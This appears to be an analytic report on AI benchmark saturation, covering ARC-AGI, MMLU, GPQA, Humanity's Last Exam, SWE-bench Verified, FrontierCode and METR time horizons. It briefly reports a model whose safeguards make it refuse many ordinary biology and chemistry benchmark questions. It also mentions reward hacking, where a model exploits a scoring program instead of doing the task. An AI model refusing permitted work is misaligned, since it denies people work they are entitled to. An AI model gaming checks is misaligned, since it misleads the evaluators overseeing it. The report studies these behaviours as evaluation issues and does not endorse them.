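| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The ranking depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the other. Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's near-perfect result shouldn't be credited to the model. But the second harness mostly lets a model retain its earlier reasoning, which human players can do without help. According to The Decoder, Chollet considers such settings fair if they were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all customers, and if testers report them along with the cost.

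NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the 30% comes from ARC Prize's hidden games and the 100% from the public ones, which anyone can study beforehand.

Better settings explain only part of the rise, because the models themselves also improved. In the standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. With their reasoning preserved, they went from 38.3% on the public games to 99.9% on the hidden ones.

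The third explanation, that models solved the benchmark by other means, is hardest to rule out for the two puzzle versions. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of a subtler kind of overfitting, in which a model benefits from knowing the benchmark even if it has never seen the test puzzles. In one case, a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's numbering of colors in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

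Systems with no general ability can also solve some of the puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure skill at one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. One way to check is to test whether a model that has solved a puzzle can use the same rule on closely related ones, as *PotARCin* (2026) sets out to do.

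Practice on grid puzzles probably raised scores on the first two versions. It is a much weaker explanation for scores on ARC-AGI-3, where the test games are hidden and the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote out the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to plan moves, which is close to the skill the games are meant to test. Developers could still learn the format from the preview and 25 public games.

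Smaller systems have also improved. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that runs on a few graphics processors without internet access. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 competition and 75.56% on that of ARC-AGI-3. In ARC-AGI-3's games, the agent tests guesses about the rules with short runs of moves and saves what it learns in files. Frieder attributes the scores to a combination of many design and training choices, which suggests that no single missing ability explained the earlier failures.

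ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, focused on what it calls the invention gap. Solvers will need to come up with new ideas, whereas in earlier versions they had to discover a rule someone else had made up.

### Easy questions, asked 16 times

In the o3 announcement, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In late 2026 such tasks were still easy to find, although the best models failed them only some of the time.

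*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that need no expertise. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five existing models had failed it and at least three of four people had solved it. The questions therefore overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, although 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the questions were finished and so could not have influenced the selection.

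Each model answered every question six times. The first column of results below gives the share of correct answers. The second gives the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
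| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 86% in the second column. For a single question, the chance of four correct answers comes from the number *c* that the model got right in its six tries:

chance that four tries are all correct = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries out of *n*. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions. Suppose a model gives 24 answers to a family, six per question, and gets 23 of them (96%) right. The chance is 1 for three of the questions and 5/15 for the fourth, so the family scores only 33%.

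Mistakes lower the overall score less when they fall on the same few questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every try, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. The actual figure is 92.4%, because the model gets a few questions wrong almost every time and is almost perfect on the rest. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall comes from questions that a model always fails and half from questions that it sometimes gets right.

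Failing one question in a family is only weakly linked to failing the others, so most of these errors don't seem to come from a missing ability. But some wordings or images are hard for nearly every model. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused very few failures.

Individual testers also made mistakes, answering the original questions in the final set correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the single-try score of every model in the table. Kelly and colleagues attribute all of these errors to the testers rather than to unclear questions. They didn't ask people the same question repeatedly or give them the variants, so nobody knows how a person would score on all 16 tries.

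Models and people tend to fail on different kinds of questions. In the larger pool of original questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Models did especially badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, two of the easiest categories for people. Of the 86 questions in the final set that all four human testers got right, 60 were answered incorrectly at least once by at least one model.

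Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and most are mistakes in counting or in judging positions or directions. Longer reasoning does little to correct these errors because the model is still working from a misread picture. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score on all 16 tries rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on questions about images.

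Human players see the ARC-AGI-3 games as images, but OpenAI's models receive each frame as text listing the contents of every square. The models never have to pick out an object in a photograph or notice that one key is partly hidden behind another, which helps explain how a model can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still miscount coffee mugs.

The gap was much larger on a harder visual test. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) compares three people with six models on 85 problems, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. The people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 types of problem. GPT-5.5 also scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The results from the visual test date from July 2026, before GPT-6.

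## How MMLU and SWE-bench Verified saturated

A benchmark can't measure further progress once a model gets a perfect score, as GPT-6.2 did on ARC-AGI-3. Most benchmarks stop measuring progress at a lower score, because some of their questions have no right answer or have a wrong one in the answer key. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, saturated at about 90%, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, saturated at about 80%.

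### MMLU from 25% to 90%

The three smaller GPT-3 models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020 scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, about what random guessing would give. The largest scored 43.9% overall, with 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry. UnifiedQA, which is less than a tenth of that model's size but had extra training on question-answering tasks, scored higher, at 48.9%.

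| Date | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% |
| December 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.6% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 90.2% |

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Hypermind's forecasters had expected an MMLU score like that of DeepMind's Gopher between June 2022 and June 2023. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) notes that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model much smaller than Gopher, had already beaten the June 2023 forecast of 63.4%. After GPT-4, progress slowed to about two points a year.

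GPT-4.1 is the only model in the table that scores above the expert estimate of 89.8%. That estimate is based on top scores from the original exams, such as the 95th-percentile score of about 87% on the US medical licensing exam. It therefore represents a hypothetical expert who is a top test-taker in all 57 subjects, which no real person is.

### Faulty questions and the ceiling

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each MMLU subject. The experts found unclear questions, questions with no correct option or more than one, and wrong answers in the answer key. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked incorrect, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

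Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the virology questions but 91% on those without errors. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first when only the error-free questions were counted.

Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have errors. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score about 93.5%, so GPT-4.1 was about three points below that ceiling.

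A model could exceed this ceiling by guessing on the faulty questions. It would match the answer key on about a quarter of them and score about 95%. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorized the questions and their official answers.

The faulty questions also make the expert estimate too high. The estimate is based on people's results on the original exams, so it doesn't account for mistakes students made when copying the questions into MMLU. If experts got 89.8% of the sound questions right and a quarter of the faulty ones, they would score about 85.6% on MMLU. GPT-4 passed that level in 2023, two years before GPT-4.1 passed the published estimate.

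### Passing the experts on GPQA

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote in 2023 for people with graduate training. Researchers mostly use its hardest 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled people from other fields who could search the web. Diamond scores are often compared with the 65% figure, but LabIndex, a site that catalogs benchmarks, lists 81.3% for experts on the Diamond questions themselves.

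Models passed the experts in late 2024. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 77.3% for its o1 model and 69.7% for a group of PhD-level experts it had recruited. In December, it announced a score of 87.7% for o3, which passed the higher baseline of 81.3%.

GPQA Diamond remained useful for at least another year, because scores kept rising and differences between models were still large enough to measure. By the end of 2025 this was no longer true. The six best results that There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* lists from December 2025 to April 2026 come from three different companies and are all between 93.2% and 94.4%. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA scores at 2 to 3 points, so a spread of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. The top three scores on its *GPQA Diamond* page in September 2026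 were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%.

The ceiling of GPQA Diamond is also uncertain. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, which would suggest a ceiling of about 92%, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3%. Either fewer questions are invalid or, as with MMLU, models give the expected answers to some of the invalid ones.

A model can also score far below its ability on a saturated test. Claude Fable 5's safeguards make it refuse many biology and chemistry questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 93.18% when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The second figure alone would make it look worse than the experts.

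### Humanity's Last Exam

As models approached the top score on MMLU, researchers built a harder test of academic knowledge. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 specialists around the world. The final set has 2,500 questions, some with images. The Nature version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the saturation of tests like MMLU as the reason for building the new one.

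The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly because, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, the organizers rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer. A first score near zero is therefore a poor measure of how much those models knew. The gains since then are more informative, especially for models released after the questions were chosen. The best score rose from 9.1% to 54.0% in 15 months, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Digital Pakistan reports that Claude Fable 5.1 reached 65.0% with tools in September 2026. The exact rate of progress is hard to work out because only some of these results allow web search or other tools.

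Selecting questions that models fail also tends to select questions whose official answers are wrong, as happened with ImageNet-Hard. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, estimated that about 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions were probably wrong. The benchmark's organizers partly confirmed the problem and planned regular corrections. Phan and colleagues estimated expert disagreement at about 15% for all public questions and about 18% for those in biology, chemistry and health. If the official answer were wrong in every disputed case, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, about 20 points above the best score.

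### A formula for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also turned their definition of saturation, under which the top models are indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, into a number. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. R is the size of the gap in standard errors. S is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

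The number n_eff is the effective size of the test. In ordinary statistics it would be the number of items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with n in the formula, the largest would almost never count as saturated.

This choice matters a great deal. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 items, the best model scores 80% and the fifth best 76%:

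| Effective size | SE, in points | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √500 ≈ 22.4 | 12.4 | 0.32 | 0.90 | Very high |
| 500 | 2.6 | 1.53 | 0.10 | Low |

The two rows use the same scores and differ only in their assumption about chance. Neither describes this benchmark well. In the second, saturation is labelled "low" even though R is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, which means the top models are statistically indistinguishable. The default, which uses √500, counts saturation as high whenever the fifth model is within about 7.5 points of a leader at 80%, even though a gap of 7.5 points on 500 items is clearly significant by the ordinary test.

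There is still a case for using an effective size smaller than n. Scores also vary with the prompt, the software that runs the test and the faulty questions, and making a test longer doesn't reduce this variation. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, enough for ordinary statistics to separate two models that score 90% and 89%, but roughly 900 of those questions are faulty and could account for the entire one-point lead. A smaller effective size allows for this uncertainty, though the theory doesn't show that the square root is the right choice.

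Akhtar and colleagues checked how much the choice matters for their own data. When they counted all the items, the benchmarks stayed in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% kept the same label. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

The index can also be high when scores are low. If the top five models in the example scored between 20% and 24%, S would still be 0.90, because the formula gives the same result for a score of 20% as for 80%. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the index doesn't measure whether models have mastered the task. Scores on a benchmark with a high index may only have stalled far below the ceiling, and they could start rising again when developers find a new method, as happened with reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1.

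### What the 60 benchmarks have in common

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. "Nearly half" is a rough figure because the labels are sensitive to where the cutoff lies. Comparisons between kinds of benchmarks are somewhat more reliable because they depend less on the cutoff.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend isn't statistically significant alone, but age still mattered when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more items mean a smaller standard error and a lower index for the same gap.

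Several common precautions made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test questions private had no visible benefit, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so even a large benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as one example, but the best score on its first version has since reached 98.5%.

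### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that the projects' developers later fixed. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should now pass, and the other checks that everything else still works.

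Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three people on each. It released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, when GPT-4o could solve 33.2% of them. The record passed 70% when o3 was announced that December, but progress then slowed. The record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

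To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly of two kinds:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working solution with a different name fails.
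- In 18.8%, the tests cover work that the description doesn't mention. One description asks for a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests check for three.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If all of them were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, less than three points above the record. Other tasks may also be faulty, since OpenAI examined only those that were hard for o3.

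But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added this setting, which could only have come from training data. Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the gain in the last six months.

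OpenAI then looked for more signs that models had seen the tasks by having GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change and the line numbers from a task's identification number alone. GPT-5 could see the official fixes and might have leaked hints, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. The results show that training exposure raised scores, but not by how much.

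OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, which had once been "confident" that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also reports that a February 2026 upgrade to the software connecting models to the tasks improved scores significantly without any change in the models.

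OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests miss parts of the requested work, so incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers found this fault in 9.4% of the tasks. It partly explains how models can score 80.3%. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%.

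SWE-Bench Pro wasn't saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives scores of 80.3% for Fable 5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark still separated these models clearly, but OpenAI no longer trusted its tests.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Even a sound test checks only whether code works. A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes an experiment to measure the difference between passing the tests and meeting maintainers' standards. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.

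Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, the newest from September 2025, and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which were human. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

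After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 points lower than scores from the automatic tests. Some rejected solutions were only untidy, but others didn't fix the problem or broke code elsewhere in the program.

Human developers can usually revise their work after a maintainer comments, while the models had one attempt. METR expects that better prompts would solve many of the problems, which would mean that weak elicitation caused them. The models benefited from METR's instruction to the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since a real project might insist on tests.

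METR is confident that the automatic scores are too high, but much less sure that they rise too fast. The adjusted acceptance rate grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For one of the three projects, the acceptance rate grew faster than the automatic score. The trend in automatic scores may therefore have been roughly right, even though their level was badly misleading.

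One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers also reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the automatic tests and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix in only 1 of 27 tasks. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two studies also measured different things, since a test can be unfair even if the solution it rejects is bad for other reasons. In addition, OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing.

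### FrontierCode and the standard of acceptance

The FrontierCode benchmark was designed around maintainers' standards from the start. Its developer, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which came out in June with 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They listed the criteria a solution should meet and marked some as "blockers", meaning they would refuse any change that failed one. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

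The grading is designed to avoid the faults of the older benchmarks. When a valid solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the tests to fit it. Other checks limit how much code a solution may change. The model being evaluated must also write tests that fail on the original faulty code, since a test that passes there would not have caught the problem.

One task requires the model to send every warning in a program through a new function. For a long warning, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves the same either way, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line of that warning. The maintainer counted this as a blocker.

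Opus 4.8 had the best scores on the first version, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Any of the three could be used as the headline figure. Fable 5 soon raised the top score on the hardest 50 to 29.3%.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, raises the standard again. The model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and tasks have 43% more blockers. New "thoroughness" criteria cover things that a careful developer would do without being told. If a bug appears in two places and the request mentions only one, the model should fix both. Scores fell for every model in Cognition's comparison:

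| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models more clearly. The gap between first and fifth place, which Akhtar and colleagues' index uses, grew from 7.1 points to 21.2. In November, Anthropic reported a new high of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

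These levels are hard to interpret without a human score, and Lu and colleagues don't report one. In METR's experiment, experienced maintainers rejected almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had accepted, so a skilled developer might also score well below 100% on FrontierCode. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info".

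### Do benchmarks wear out faster now?

Many researchers believe that newer benchmarks saturate faster than older ones. *Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021) helped popularize this idea. It reported that programs took about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six years on ImageNet and about one year on GLUE. *Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation in Artificial Intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) studied 3,765 benchmarks and found that many approached saturation quickly and many others never came into wide use.

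Recent examples seem to continue the trend. MMLU scores took more than four years to reach 90%, while GPQA Diamond stopped distinguishing the top models after a little over two. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, about as long as it took a model to pass the human average on SuperGLUE. METR's suite of timed tasks is becoming less useful in a different way, as its error bars widen when models complete its longest tasks.

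However, these dates mark different events. Kiela and colleagues measured how long systems took to reach human level. That point depends on the choice of human baseline and can come long before saturation, as it did on GPQA. SWE-bench Verified ended as much because of faulty tests and models' exposure to it in training as because of high scores. The dates also depend on how hard a benchmark was at release. When GLUE came out, systems already scored 70, compared with 87 for people.

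Comparing only benchmarks that have already saturated also biases the result toward short lifespans. Any 2025 benchmark in that group must have saturated in less than two years, and slower ones from the same year aren't counted yet, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which has a best score of 65% after 20 months.

Akhtar and colleagues' data largely avoid this bias because they include benchmarks that haven't saturated. The newest benchmarks were almost as likely to be saturated as the oldest, as we would expect if newer benchmarks saturate faster. But the index can't distinguish a benchmark that models have mastered from one on which they all score similarly low, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

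## METR's time horizon, which measures AI by how long people take

METR's time horizon measures AI in units of human working time, so it isn't capped at 100% as a percentage score is. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The longest horizon of any public model was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026.

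### From human times to a horizon

The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds and the longest more than a day. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four professionals attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. The ordinary average would be 20 minutes longer, because slow attempts raise it more.

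METR then runs the model six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Before these runs, testers fix spurious failures on a separate practice set. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program instead of doing the task.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

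ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

α reflects the model's ability, and β measures how fast its chances of success fall as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

Take a made-up model with α = 6 and β = 1, and measure time in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^6 = 64 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The curve gives these chances of success:

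| Human time, in minutes | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

Real curves can be much flatter. On LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. On a curve through those two points, GPT-5 would have about a 26% chance of completing a task that takes people eight hours, but would fail about one in six tasks that take them 17 minutes.

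Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a trend through the frontier models, meaning those with the longest horizon so far when they came out. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that horizons double at regular intervals. If the doubling time is d months, then

growth per year = 2^(12/d)

If horizons double every 7 months, they multiply by about 3.3 each year, and if they double every 3.6 months, by about 10. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method estimates horizons without using models' release dates, so it doesn't build in exponential growth.

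A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. METR finds that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model could do 27 one-hour tasks in a row. A typical long task might be debugging a complicated program in which each repair reveals another problem.

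On a given task near its horizon, a model usually succeeds every time or fails every time, rather than succeeding on about half its attempts. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. Many failures near a model's horizon therefore look more like missing abilities or faulty tasks than occasional slips.

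Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote on METR's website in January 2026 that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model might score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

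### The results up to January 2026

METR published its first results in March 2025, using 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 56 minutes. The horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Kwa considers this rate much more reliable than the horizon of any particular model. He says it hardly matters whether the horizon of GPT-2, the earliest model, was half a second or three seconds. A line through just GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out six years later, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 7.1 months if it was three seconds. A sixfold difference in GPT-2's horizon changes the doubling time by only about a quarter.

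In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or weaknesses that made reward hacking easy. METR then tested 14 models again:

| Model | Horizon on the first task set, in minutes | Horizon in version 1.1, in minutes | 95% interval in version 1.1 |
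|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which could also change a horizon. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 minutes with the new, although the confidence intervals overlapped widely. METR attributes most of the changes in version 1.1 to the new tasks and to chance.

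The new tasks also changed the estimated rate of progress because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The next table converts METR's doubling times into yearly growth.

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | First | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | First | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| From 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
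| From 2024 | First | 109 days | 10 times |
| From 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR rounds the first figure to seven months. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days with the new tasks, but METR kept the old estimates for models released before 2023, so this is a weak test.

In both task sets, the doubling time is shorter when the fit includes only recent models, which suggests that progress sped up. The size of the speedup is uncertain. The fits that start in 2024 use fewer models over a shorter period, and changing only the task set moves their estimate of the time horizon's growth from 10-fold a year to 17-fold.

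### Why the error bars widen

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5's horizon was a little over five hours, so the increase would imply a doubling time of about two months. But the interval is so wide that this comparison means very little.

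The interval is wide because METR had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. According to Cotra, METR's set included 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. If a model solves five of eight tasks of a certain length, its true success rate at that length could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%, so its horizon might be shorter than that length or much longer.

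METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and estimating the horizon again for each one. If a sample leaves out several of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, it contains little evidence of where the model starts to fail, and the estimated horizon can be extremely long. Samples with extra failures lower the estimate less, because many results on shorter tasks keep it from falling far. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is therefore more than five times its estimated horizon, while the lower limit is a little under half the estimate.

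Unlike MMLU scores, which bunch together near a ceiling, a saturated time horizon can keep rising, but it becomes too imprecise to rank the best models. On May 8, 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

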